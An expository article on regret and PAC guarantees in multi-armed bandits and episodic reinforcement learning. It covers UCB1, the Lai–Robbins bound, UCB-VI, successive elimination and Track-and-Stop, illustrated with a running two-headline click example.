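# Regret and PAC guarantees in sequential learning: why they call for different algorithms

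## Two goals for a learner, and how to tell which applies

Sequential learning, a branch of learning and decision theory, studies learners that collect their own data by acting. In each round, the learner uses its past rewards to pick an option, then receives a reward for that option. It sees nothing about the options it didn't pick, so it can only find out about an option, even a bad one, by trying it. The mathematical model dates from 1933, when William Thompson wrote about assigning treatments to patients in medical trials. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists web search, advertising, pricing, data-centre design and robot control among its later uses.

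Researchers judge such a learner by one of two standards. Regret is the reward the learner loses while it learns, compared with always choosing the best option. A probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee usually means that, by the end of learning, the learner will very likely have found an option close to the best. Kaufmann (2025), in *From regret to PAC RL*, describes the two aims as behaving well during learning and learning a good behaviour, regardless of the rewards collected along the way. They need different algorithms because the options with the highest rewards are often not the most informative.

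### Bandits, contexts and episodes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, the learner picks one of K arms and receives a random reward from that arm's fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. Slivkins gives the example of a news site that shows each visitor one headline and earns 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Suppose the site has two headlines, and visitors click on the better one with probability 0.6 and on the worse one with probability 0.5. This two-armed bandit is the running example.

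In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information, called the context, before each choice. The goal is to find a good policy, a rule that chooses an arm based on the context, because the best arm may differ between readers. For example, suppose 60% of local readers and 10% of other readers click a football headline, while 30% of each group click a stock-market headline. If half the readers are local, always showing football gets an average of 0.35 clicks per reader, and always showing the stock market gets 0.30. Showing football to local readers and the stock market to the rest gets 0.45.

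In an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), the learner moves through states for H steps, which make up one episode, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the next state. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example that is hard to learn. The learner starts in a waiting state and decides at which step to leave it. It then picks one action and lands, with roughly even odds, in a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step or a bad state that gives none. Rewards start only after the last possible moment to leave, so waiting doesn't reduce the total reward. Only one action, taken at one particular step, slightly raises the chance of reaching the good state. With ten possible leaving times and three actions, the learner has thirty combinations to tell apart, so the problem behaves like a bandit with thirty arms.

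One vocabulary covers all three settings. A round is one arm pull or one episode. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, which in a plain bandit is simply an arm. Write V(π) for the expected reward of policy π in one round, and V* for that of the best policy. The gap of π is

Δ(π) = V* − V(π).

The worse headline in the running example has a gap of 0.1, and so does always showing football in the contextual example. Gaps in an MDP can be larger, up to H when rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step.

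If the learner plays policy πₜ in round t, its cumulative regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Δ(π₁) + Δ(π₂) + … + Δ(π_T).

"Regret" without an adjective means this sum. It uses the expected reward of each policy, so a lucky run of clicks on the worse headline does not reduce it. R(T) is still random, because the learner's choices depend on earlier clicks. In the running example, regret equals 0.1 times the number of visitors who saw the worse headline. A site that alternates between the two headlines for 10,000 visitors has a regret of 500 clicks.

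### The policy played and the policy recommended

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, separate two decisions that ordinary bandit problems run together. In each round their learner pulls an arm and sees the reward. It then names an arm, which may be a different one, as its answer should the experiment stop there. The arm it pulls is the played policy, and the arm it names is the recommended policy, written π̂. Simple regret is the gap of the recommendation alone:

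r = Δ(π̂).

After 1,000 visitors, the alternating site has lost 50 clicks. It shows visitor 1,000 the worse headline just as it did visitor 2, so the played policies have not improved. But if the site stops there and recommends the headline with the higher observed click rate, the chance that it picks the wrong one is under one in a thousand, and its expected simple regret is below 0.0001.

A learner can recommend a policy it has never played. In the contextual example, a site could choose each reader's headline by tossing a coin. This earns 0.325 per visitor, a gap of 0.125 that persists as long as the site keeps tossing coins. But from the data, the site can learn how each kind of reader responds to each headline and work out the rule that earns 0.45.

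A full procedure for naming a policy therefore has three parts, which Kaufmann and Garivier call the sampling rule, the stopping rule and the recommendation rule (*Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, 2017). A pure regret minimiser needs only the sampling rule. Bubeck and colleagues proved a theorem that limits how good a learner with very low regret can be at naming the best arm.

### Two meanings of PAC

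The term PAC comes from Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of learning from examples. A PAC guarantee has two parameters. The accuracy ε is the largest gap the user will accept, and the confidence parameter δ is the probability with which the guarantee may fail. Writers on sequential learning use these parameters in two different guarantees.

The promise of (ε, δ)-PAC identification is that the learner stops after some number of rounds τ and recommends a policy that satisfies

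P(Δ(π̂) ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

What the learner plays before stopping doesn't matter, except that the sample complexity τ should be small. Kaufmann and Garivier call this the fixed-confidence setting. In the fixed-budget setting, the user sets the number of rounds in advance and the learner tries to minimize the probability of a wrong answer.

Mistake-count PAC has no stopping point and no recommendation. Let N(ε) be the number of rounds, over the learner's whole unlimited life, in which it plays a policy with a gap above ε. The promise is that

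P(N(ε) > F) ≤ δ,

where F is a bound that may grow only polynomially as the problem gets larger or the demands get stricter. The idea is Sham Kakade's, from 2003, and the usual name for such algorithms is PAC-MDP. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, point out how far it is from Valiant's notion, which they call more "off-line" because the learner makes all its mistakes before it gives its answer. A PAC-MDP learner may make its mistakes at any time, and they may be of any size.

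The shared name causes confusion. Domingues and colleagues note that Dann and Brunskill studied PAC-MDP algorithms in 2015 but proved their lower bound for a different quantity, the number of episodes before a learner can output a good policy. "Sample complexity" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the number of mistakes or the time until stopping.

An identification guarantee easily gives a mistake bound. If a learner identifies a good policy within 500 rounds with probability 1 − δ, and plays it from then on, it has at most 500 bad rounds with the same probability. Turning a mistake bound into an identification guarantee takes more work, because the bound does not show which rounds were bad. A learner with a lifetime bound of 500 bad rounds may still have 499 of them to come.

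The choice of ε matters in both versions. In the running example, either headline is acceptable when ε is 0.2, so there is nothing to learn. The learner has to find the better headline only when ε is below 0.1, and N(ε) is then the number of times it shows the worse one.

### What each criterion counts

Suppose a learner plays five policies with gaps 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0. Its regret is 1.1. It makes two mistakes at ε = 0.2 and three at ε = 0.05. Its simple regret is 0 if it recommends the policy from round 5, and 0.5 if it recommends the one from round 1. The table compares this sequence with four others, for a learner that recommends the last policy it played.

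| Gaps in rounds 1 to 5 | Regret | Mistakes at ε = 0.2 | Simple regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.22 in every round | 1.1 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 in every round | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | 2.1 | 2 | 0 |

Reversing the order changes neither the regret nor the mistake count, even though the learner now performs badly at the end. Doubling the two worst gaps raises the regret but not the mistake count. Reducing the gap from 0.22 to 0.2 in every round lowers the mistake count from five to zero but barely changes the regret.

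Over long periods, a learner can do very well by one measure and very badly by the other. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, describe regret as the area under the curve of gaps, and the mistake count as the number of rounds in which the curve is above a fixed level ε. Suppose a learner's gap is 0.5 in rounds whose number is a perfect square and zero in all others. After a million rounds its regret is only 500, or 0.0005 per round, which is very low by most standards. But it never stops making mistakes, so no finite mistake bound holds for any ε below 0.5. A learner with a gap of 0.1 in every round makes no mistakes at ε = 0.2, but its regret after a million rounds is 100,000.

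Dann and colleagues give the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects. Their stricter criterion, Uniform-PAC, bounds the number of mistakes for every ε at once. A uniform last-iterate guarantee, also stricter, bounds the gap in every round.

### Who bears the cost of learning

Regret is the right measure when bad choices during learning harm the people involved or waste resources, because each bad round is then a loss in itself. When a bad choice is no worse to try than a good one, only the number of trials and the quality of the final answer matter, so the problem is one of identification.

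Bubeck and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, all the participants are ill, and a wrong treatment does them great harm. They are being treated during the trial itself, so it should keep cumulative regret low. A company choosing between several formulas for a skin cream can measure something like skin moisture on test subjects before the product goes on sale. Only the quality of the cream it sells matters, so the regret during testing is irrelevant.

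The running example shows how much this can matter with the same two arms. Suppose the arms are treatments that cure 60% and 50% of patients, for a disease with 1,000 patients in all. Splitting the patients evenly means 50 fewer cures than giving everyone the better treatment, and no patients are left to benefit from what was learned. Suppose instead that the arms are two versions of a web page, which sell to 60% and 50% of visitors, and that the site tests them on 1,000 visitors before showing one version to a million more. The test still loses 50 sales, but choosing the wrong version afterwards loses 100,000. Kaufmann and Garivier describe this second case, known as A/B testing, by saying that the company agrees to lose some profit during a test phase, provided that the phase is short.

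Sometimes bad choices made during learning harm no one. Simple regret grew out of work on computer Go, where a program simulates many games before it makes a move. Bubeck and colleagues observe that simulating a bad move takes the same computing time as simulating a good one, so there is no reason to avoid bad moves during the search.

The field of application does not determine which goal applies. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives personalisation, recommendation and advertising as typical uses of regret minimisation, and crowdsourcing and biomedical experiments as typical uses of identification, so medicine appears under both goals. The severe-disease case is also idealised, since most trials are meant to help later patients as well, and Slivkins describes the original purpose of bandit designs as getting useful scientific data while limiting harm to the patients in the trial.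 The cosmetic test would be closer to the medical one if the cream might cause a rash.

Mistake-count PAC suits a learner that runs indefinitely and whose users would not notice a shortfall below ε. It is a poor fit when the severity of a failure matters, because it counts a disaster and a shortfall just over ε as one mistake each.

### Worst cases and particular cases

A guarantee also has to specify the problems it covers. A minimax bound holds for the hardest problem in a class, while an instance-dependent bound gets smaller when the problem is easy, usually because the gaps are large.

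For bandits with K arms, Kaufmann and Garivier give a minimax lower bound of √(KT)/20, meaning that every algorithm has at least this much expected regret on some problem. A rough calculation with two arms explains the √T. Telling the arms apart when the gap is Δ takes about 1/Δ² pulls. Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so the learner accumulates about 1/Δ before it knows which arm is better. Its regret also can't exceed ΔT, the total from playing the worse arm in every round. These two limits are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where the regret is about √T. Regret is lower when the gap is larger, because the learner detects it sooner, or smaller, because the worse arm is then nearly as good. With 10,000 rounds, the hardest gap is around 0.01.

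The running example is easier than the worst case. Kaufmann and Garivier report that a standard "upper confidence bound" algorithm has an expected regret of about log(T)/(2Δ) for each inferior arm with 0/1 rewards, plus a smaller term. For Δ = 0.1, this gives 46 lost clicks after 10,000 visitors and 69 after a million, while √T grows from 100 to 1,000. Minimax bounds are meant for near-ties, where this formula is not useful. With a gap of 0.001, it gives a regret of about 4,600 after 10,000 rounds, when even the worst learner could lose only 10.

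For MDPs with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, whose transitions may differ from step to step, Domingues and colleagues proved minimax lower bounds for both goals. Up to constant factors, regret over T episodes is at least √(H³SAT), and identification takes at least H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² episodes. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the identification formula gives about 960,000 episodes. Halving ε quadruples that number, while cutting the chance of failure from 5% to 0.25% only doubles it, so greater confidence requires far fewer extra episodes than greater accuracy.

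*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm whose expected regret matches the lower bound with no extra logarithmic factor, once T is large enough. The paper then uses this algorithm to derive one for identification, which matches the identification bound when ε is small and δ is not extremely small.

### Averages and bad luck

Finally, PAC guarantees hold with high probability by definition, while regret bounds can hold either with high probability or in expectation. A high-probability regret bound limits R(T) in all but a fraction δ of runs. A bound in expectation limits the average of R(T) over many imagined runs of the same learner.

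A learner can have low expected regret and still do very badly in rare runs. On the running example with 10,000 rounds, one learner might always have a regret of 50. Another might have a regret of 40 in 99% of runs, but settle on the worse arm at once in the remaining 1% and have a regret of 1,000. The second learner's expected regret is 49.6, which is slightly better, but a hospital that will run its trial once may well prefer the first.

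This happens even with algorithms whose expected regret is optimal. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, explain that these algorithms explore just enough to get a good average, which makes them fragile. Fan and Glynn had earlier shown that, for some families of reward distributions, the probability of regret above x falls only about as fast as 1/x over a wide range, so regret ten times as large is only about ten times as rare.

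In some problems, no algorithm can keep regret low both on average and with high probability. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) shows that when A of the K arms are tied for best, expected regret can be as low as about √T·(K − A)/K. But any algorithm that comes close to this rate will, on some problem, have regret of order √T with probability of order (K − A)/K, ignoring logarithmic factors. If 90 of 100 arms are best, the average is low because most runs have little regret, but roughly a tenth of them still have regret of order √T.

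Zamir and colleagues describe the usual way to convert a high-probability bound into a bound on the average, which is to assume the worst possible loss whenever the high-probability bound fails. In the running example, the worst loss over 10,000 rounds is 1,000, so a bound that fails in 5% of runs can add 50 to the average, and that addition grows in proportion to T. Setting δ = 1/T reduces it to 0.1 but loosens the high-probability bound, which normally contains log(1/δ). That term rises from 3.0 to 9.2.

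## Designing a learner for low regret

It is easy to accidentally build a learner that can settle on the worse headline. Suppose a site shows each headline once, then always shows the one with the higher observed click rate. If the first visitor to the better headline doesn't click and the first visitor to the worse one does, the better headline's observed rate is 0. The worse headline's rate can fall but never reach 0, so the site never shows the better headline again. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. Over a million visitors, expected regret is therefore at least 20,000 clicks.

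This is the greedy rule. A common fix, ε-greedy, shows a random headline with a small probability ε (not the PAC accuracy, which is also written ε). With ε = 0.1, the site shows the worse headline to at least 5% of visitors for as long as the rule runs, which loses 5,000 clicks per million visitors. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002) that regret grows only logarithmically if the exploration probability falls in proportion to 1/t. But their rule needs a lower bound on the gap, which the learner usually doesn't know. In their experiments, the rule almost always performed best when it was well tuned, but its performance degraded quickly when it wasn't.

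### Optimism and the UCB1 algorithm

A better approach is optimism in the face of uncertainty. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes this as finding the most favourable environment consistent with the data and doing whatever would be best there. In a bandit, this means playing the arm with the highest mean that the data allow. If that arm is the best, the learner loses nothing. If it isn't, its rewards will be lower than expected and the learner's estimate will come down.

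UCB1, the algorithm that Auer and colleagues analysed, has two steps, which Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, sets out:

1. Play each arm once.
2. In every later round t, play the arm with the largest index, x̄ + √(2 ln t / n), where x̄ is the arm's average reward so far and n is the number of times the learner has pulled it.

The second term of the index, the bonus, comes from Hoeffding's inequality: the average of n rewards between 0 and 1 falls short of the true mean by a or more with probability at most exp(−2na²). Setting a equal to the bonus makes this bound t⁻⁴, so the index is very unlikely to be below the arm's true mean.

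The bonus shrinks as the arm gets more pulls, because the average becomes more reliable. At visitor 1,000, a headline shown 100 times has a bonus of 0.37, and one shown 400 times has a bonus of 0.19. The bonus also grows slowly with time, so at visitor 1,000,000 a headline shown 100 times has a bonus of 0.53. This growth prevents the greedy rule's trap, because an arm that isn't pulled will eventually have the largest index and get another try.

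Suppose that after 1,000 visitors the observed click rates are exactly 0.6 and 0.5. If the site has shown the better headline 850 times and the worse one 150 times, their indices are 0.73 and 0.80, so UCB1 shows the worse one next. If it has shown them 600 and 400 times, the indices are 0.75 and 0.69, so UCB1 shows the better one. The indices are equal at about 750 and 250 showings.

### How often UCB1 plays a bad arm

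The proof that UCB1 works is short. Take an arm with gap Δ. UCB1 can only play it in round t if at least one of these is true:

- the best arm's index is below its true mean;
- the bad arm's average is above its true mean by more than its bonus;
- the bad arm's bonus is more than Δ/2.

If all three are false, the bad arm's index is at most its true mean plus two bonuses. That sum is no more than the best arm's true mean, which is below the best arm's index, so UCB1 doesn't choose the bad arm.

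The bonus falls to Δ/2 once the arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² pulls, so the third condition can only account for about that many. The other two are bad luck. Auer and colleagues add up their probabilities over all rounds and all possible numbers of pulls, and get at most 1 + π²/3, or about 4.3, further pulls. If N(T) is the number of times UCB1 plays the bad arm in T rounds, then

E[N(T)] ≤ 8 ln T / Δ² + 4.3.

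Each pull adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 8 ln T / Δ in total. For the two headlines and a million visitors, the upper bounds are 11,052 showings of the worse headline and a regret of about 1,105.

The 8 is an artefact of the simple proof. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report a sharper analysis, in which the bonus √(α ln t / 2n) gives a regret of about α ln T / (2Δ) for any α above 1. UCB1 is the case α = 4, so its regret in the example is about 276 clicks. Halving the bonus lowers α to 1 and the regret to the 69 clicks given earlier.

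### Why some early rounds must go badly

No algorithm can avoid this regret altogether. A learner can't rule out that an arm is the best without trying it, and a few tries don't give enough confidence. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how many tries a learner needs.

Their theorem covers learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem in the class. This condition excludes a site that always shows the first headline, which has no regret if it happens to be right and enormous regret if it is wrong. For 0/1 rewards, any such learner must pull an arm with mean μ, when the best mean is μ*, at least about

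ln T / kl(μ, μ*)

times in expectation as T grows, where

kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one observation gives, on average, that the mean is p and not q.

Kaufmann and Garivier give a short proof that compares two worlds differing only in the second headline's click rate. The rate is 0.5 in the first world, which is the real one, and slightly above 0.6 in the second, where that headline is the better one. The learner can tell the worlds apart only by showing that headline. If it wrongly gives up on the headline in the second world, it loses an amount proportional to T, so the chance of that mistake has to be close to 1/T. This requires evidence of roughly T to 1 against the second world. Each showing adds about 0.0204 to the logarithm of the odds, so 100 showings typically give odds of only 8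 to 1. Odds of a million to 1 take about 680 showings.

The arithmetic for the example is

kl(0.5, 0.6) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.0912 + 0.1116 = 0.0204.

The bound on showings of the worse headline is therefore ln T / 0.0204, or about 49 ln T. At T = 1,000,000, ln T is 13.8, which gives about 680 showings and a regret of about 68 clicks.

The formula is asymptotic, so it describes the growth rate for very large T and does not set a minimum for any particular T. For 100 visitors, it gives 226 showings of the worse headline, which is impossible. Up to about 630 visitors, it gives more showings of the worse headline than a site would get by choosing headlines with a coin toss. Even at a million visitors, an algorithm could have a regret below 68 without contradicting the theorem.

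The site shows the worse headline mostly to early visitors. If the number of these showings grows like 49 ln t, where t is the number of visitors so far, about one visitor in 20 sees the worse headline around visitor 1,000, and about one in 2,000 around visitor 100,000. The showings never stop, though, because every tenfold increase in visitors adds about 113 more.

The means determine how much the exact formula improves on one that uses only the gap. Since kl(μ, μ*) is always at least 2Δ², the exact bound is never more than ln T / (2Δ²) pulls. In the running example, the exact bound and this limit are nearly equal, at 49 ln T and 50 ln T. With click rates of 1% and 2%, they are 321 ln T and 5,000 ln T, because rewards vary much less when clicks are that rare. The KL-UCB algorithm takes advantage of this by using kl to decide which means are still plausible, and it matches the Lai–Robbins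 bound for 0/1 rewards. Panda and Agrawal prove the corresponding result for a much wider class of reward distributions, including some with heavy tails.

### The worst case with K arms

When arms are nearly tied, the relevant rate is the minimax one, √(KT). The earlier two-arm calculation explained the √T, and the √K comes from dividing the pulls among K arms. Suppose one arm is better than the rest by Δ. The learner can pull each arm about T/K times, and it needs about 1/Δ² pulls of each to detect the gap. These two numbers are equal when Δ = √(K/T), so the learner may only just find the best arm by the end, after losing about ΔT = √(KT). With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, each arm gets about 1,000 pulls, this gap is about 0.03 and the loss is about 316, ignoring constants.

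UCB1 comes close to this rate. Arms with a gap below some threshold d add at most dT to the regret in total, and each of the others adds at most about 8 ln T / d. Choosing the best d gives a total of order √(KT ln T). Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that a modified algorithm, MOSS, removes the extra logarithm. On easier problems, however, MOSS's guarantee depends only on the smallest gap, so a single arm that is nearly as good as the best can weaken the bound for all the arms.

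### Optimism with states: UCB-VI

A Markov decision process has too many policies to treat each as an arm. With 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, there are 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, ways to assign an action to every state at every step. But policies share states and actions, so one episode gives information about many of them.

Random exploration also works badly here. If a reward requires ten correct choices in a row, with four actions available each time, a learner acting at random finds it about once in a million episodes. To explore efficiently, the learner has to plan how to reach the states it knows little about.

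UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration), which Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, does this by adding a bonus and planning backwards. Before each episode, it uses past data to estimate p̂ₕ(s′|s,a), the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s at step h. Starting at the last step, with a value of zero after the episode ends, it then computes

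Qₕ(s,a) = min{H, rₕ(s,a) + bₕ(s,a) + Σ p̂ₕ(s′|s,a) Vₕ₊₁(s′)},

where rₕ is the reward, bₕ is the bonus, the sum is over next states s′, and Vₕ(s) is the largest Qₕ(s,a) over actions. During the episode, the learner takes the action with the largest Q in whatever state it reaches. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give a simple version of the bonus,

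bₕ(s,a) = 2H √(ln(SAHT/δ) / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has taken that action in that state at that step. This bonus contains T, so a learner that doesn't know the horizon has to guess one and restart when it runs out.

Backward planning carries the bonus from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose a learner can enter one of two rooms and already knows where the doors lead. The first room has given a prize in 50% of 400 visits and the second in 40% of 25 visits. If the bonus is 2/√n after n visits, the rooms' optimistic values are 0.6 and 0.8. The learner chooses the second door because it is less certain about the room behind it, even though it has nothing to learn about the door itself.

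The regret proof first shows that, with high probability, the optimistic values are never below the true optimal values. Both are zero after the last step, and the proof works backward from there. If the bound holds at step h + 1, it also holds at step h, because the bonus covers the error in the estimated transitions. The gap of the policy played is therefore at most its optimistic value minus its true value. This difference is roughly the sum of the bonuses along the episode, plus estimation errors of similar size. The gap can only be large when the learner visits parts of the environment it has little data on, and those visits shrink the bonuses.

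The last step is to add up the bonuses. For one combination of step, state and action, N visits contribute 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is at most 2√N. The HT visits are divided among HSA combinations, so the total is at most 2H√(SAT). Multiplying by the H in the bonus gives regret of order √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithms and terms that matter less as T grows.

A finer bonus removes a factor of √H. The simple one allows for the largest possible variation in future reward at every step. But over an episode, these variances add up only to the variance of the total reward, which is at most H². Azar and colleagues use this to build a bonus from the observed variance. The resulting regret is of order

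√(H³SAT)

when transitions may differ from step to step, and √(H²SAT) when they may not. (Azar and colleagues write the latter as √(HSAT), because their T counts steps instead of episodes.) Both match the lower bounds that Domingues and colleagues proved, up to logarithms. The first is the bandit rate √(KT) with HSA arms, multiplied by H because an episode can be worth up to H.

These rates describe very long runs. For transitions that don't change between steps, Azar and colleagues state their bound with explicit constants, including a term of 2500H²S²AL², where L is a logarithm. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the whole bound exceeds the worst possible regret, 10 per episode, until about 60 billion episodes have passed. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

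### How a bad bonus shows in the regret curve

If a learner explores too little, its regret grows linearly in some runs, as the greedy rule's does in at least a fifth of runs. If it explores too much, its regret rises steeply for a long time before the growth slows. Auer and colleagues saw both patterns when they varied their algorithms' parameters.

The table shows the regret on the two headlines for three bonus widths, assuming that observed click rates always equal the true ones. It also includes the coin toss for comparison.

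| Bonus | 1,000 visitors | 10,000 visitors | 1,000,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of UCB1's | 13 | 31 | 66 |
| UCB1's | 25 | 88 | 249 |
| Twice UCB1's | 36 | 193 | 904 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 500 | 50,000 |

A smaller bonus gives lower regret in every column of the table, but only because the calculation leaves out the possibility of unlucky samples. With no bonus at all, the table would show regret close to zero.

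*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) shows that when algorithms that match the Lai–Robbins bound do badly, it is usually because the best arm gives low rewards in its first few pulls and the learner then neglects it. Suppose the better headline gets no clicks in its first ten showings, which happens in about one run in 9,500. With a basic form of KL-UCB, the site won't show it again until about visitor 2,400, and loses nearly 240 clicks as a result. With UCB1, which has a wider bonus, the site shows it again at about visitor 60. Each additional showing without a click makes the streak 2.5 times less likely but roughly doubles KL-UCB's delay, so a delay ten times as long is only about 21 times as rare.

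More exploration makes runs with very high regret rarer. Fan and Glynn prove that multiplying the amount of exploration by 1 + b makes the probability of regret above x fall at least about as fast as x^−(1+b). With twice the exploration, regret above 10x is about a hundred times rarer than regret above x, but expected regret also roughly doubles. Extra exploration also helps when the model is wrong. Without it, expected regret can grow almost in proportion to T if rewards are normally distributed and the best arm's rewards vary more than the designer assumed.

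An average can hide a few bad runs, so it helps to plot runs separately. A curve that stays straight late in a run, when others have flattened, suggests that the learner has abandoned the best arm. A straight start is harder to interpret, especially in a Markov decision process. With 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, the simple UCB-VI bonus for each combination of step, state and action exceeds the cap of H until the learner has tried that combination 94 times. The learner needs at least 7,520 episodes to try all 800 combinations 94 times each, so a curve may still be steep after 5,000 episodes only because the bonus is large.

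## Designing a learner to name a good arm

A learner that only has to name the better headline doesn't need to limit how often it shows the worse one. Its design consists of a sampling rule, a stopping rule and a recommendation rule. The recommendation rule is usually easy, because naming the arm with the highest average reward works well. Most of the design effort goes into the other two.

### Equal sampling

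The simplest design shows each headline m times and names the one with the higher observed click rate. It names the wrong headline only if the worse headline's observed rate is at least as high as the better one's. Bubeck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to show that this happens with probability at most exp(−mΔ²).

For the two headlines, with a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, the site needs

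exp(−0.01m) = 0.000001, so m = ln(1,000,000)/0.01 = 13.8/0.01 ≈ 1,380.

That is about 2,760 visitors in all and a regret of 138 clicks. Hoeffding's inequality is a little conservative here, and a normal approximation gives about 1,100 showings of each headline. Making an error ten times less likely takes only 230 more showings of each.

This calculation uses the gap, which the site doesn't know. The site could use the accuracy ε instead, because ln(K/δ)/ε² pulls of each of K arms are enough whatever the gaps are. But then it runs the same long test even when the gaps between headlines turn out to be large.

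Equal sampling also wastes pulls on clearly inferior arms. Suppose the site adds two headlines with click rates of 0.3 and 0.2. By the same formula, about 150 and 90 showings, respectively, would distinguish them from the best headline, but equal sampling shows each of them 1,380 times.

### Successive elimination

Successive elimination drops arms as soon as the data allow. In the version analysed by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, the learner repeats three steps until one arm remains, and then recommends that arm:

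1. Pull every surviving arm once.
2. Compute the confidence width αₜ = √(ln(cKt²/δ)/t), where t is the number of pulls each surviving arm has had and c is a constant above 4.
3. Discard every arm whose average is at least 2αₜ below the highest average.

By Hoeffding's inequality, an arm's average after t pulls differs from its true mean by αₜ or more with probability at most 2δ/(cKt²). Adding this bound up over all K arms and all values of t gives (2δ/c)(π²/6), which is less than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every average is within αₜ of its true mean at every check. In that case, no arm can lead the best arm by 2αₜ, so the best arm is never eliminated.

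An arm with gap Δ goes at the latest when αₜ falls to Δ/4, because its average must then trail the best arm's by at least Δ − 2αₜ, which is at least 2αₜ. This takes a number of pulls of order ln(K/(δΔ))/Δ². Leaving aside the smaller logarithms, the total is of order

(sum of 1/Δ² over the arms) × ln(1/δ),

where the best arm counts as if it had the runner-up's gap. For the four headlines, the sum is 100 + 100 + 11 + 6 = 217, while equal sampling has 4 × 100 = 400. With 18 more headlines at a click rate of 0.2, the sum rises to only 330, and the figure for equal sampling rises to 2,200.

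Successive elimination has large constants. If observed click rates always equal the true ones, the algorithm with c = 5 and δ = 0.000001 shows each of the original two headlines about 14,000 times, ten times as many as equal sampling with a known gap. Part of the difference comes from slack in the analysis, since Hoeffding's inequality would allow a width smaller by a factor of √2, which would halve the number of showings. Much of the rest comes from not knowing the gap and from checking after every pull.

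Near-ties are a bigger problem, because detecting a gap of 0.001 takes about 10,000 times as many pulls as detecting a gap of 0.1. If two arms tie for best, the algorithm will probably never stop. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore suggest also stopping once each of the k surviving arms has been pulled on the order of ln(k/δ)/ε² times, and naming the arm with the highest average. This gives an (ε, δ)-PAC guarantee, and each arm needs at most about 1/ε² pulls, up to a logarithmic factor.

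The same paper has a second algorithm, median elimination, which discards the half of the arms with the lower sample means in each phase. It reduces the worst-case number of pulls from order K·ln(K/δ)/ε² to order K·ln(1/δ)/ε², which matches the lower bound up to a constant. It needs fewer pulls because the best arm doesn't have to survive each phase, as long as some arm nearly as good does.

But that constant is huge. Median elimination pulls every arm 64·ln(6/δ)/ε² times in its opening phase, while the paper's analysis shows that equal sampling needs at most 2·ln(2K/δ)/ε² pulls of each arm in total. At δ = 0.05, median elimination's opening phase takes fewer pulls than all of equal sampling only if there are more than about 10⁶⁵ arms.

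### The proportions behind Track-and-Stop

Successive elimination pulls all surviving arms equally often, which isn't always the best way to divide the pulls. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Garivier and Kaufmann, 2016) derives the best proportions and the number of rounds they require.

As in the proof of the Lai–Robbins bound, the learner has to collect enough evidence to tell the true means μ from alternative means λ under which a different arm is best. If it errs with probability at most δ in either case, and Nₐ is the number of times it pulls arm a before stopping, then

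Σ E[Nₐ]·kl(μₐ, λₐ) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ),

where the sum is over arms. The right-hand side is close to ln(1/δ) when δ is small.

This has to hold for every alternative, so the hardest one to rule out determines how long the learner needs. Suppose the learner gives arm a a share wₐ of its pulls. Against the alternative λ, it then collects Σ wₐ·kl(μₐ, λₐ) of evidence per round. The ideal shares maximise this rate for the hardest alternative:

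1/τ* = max over w of min over λ of Σ wₐ·kl(μₐ, λₐ).

Any learner that meets the δ guarantee on every problem with a unique best arm needs an average of at least about τ*·ln(1/δ) rounds.

For the two headlines, the hardest alternative has both click rates at about 0.55, with the second a hair above the first. The ideal shares are almost equal, at 50.2% for the better headline and 49.8% for the worse. They give 0.00506 of evidence per visitor, so τ* is about 198, and the learner needs at least 198 × 13.8 ≈ 2,730 visitors on average. (A site that knows the gap can beat this figure, because it doesn't have to be right about closer pairs.)

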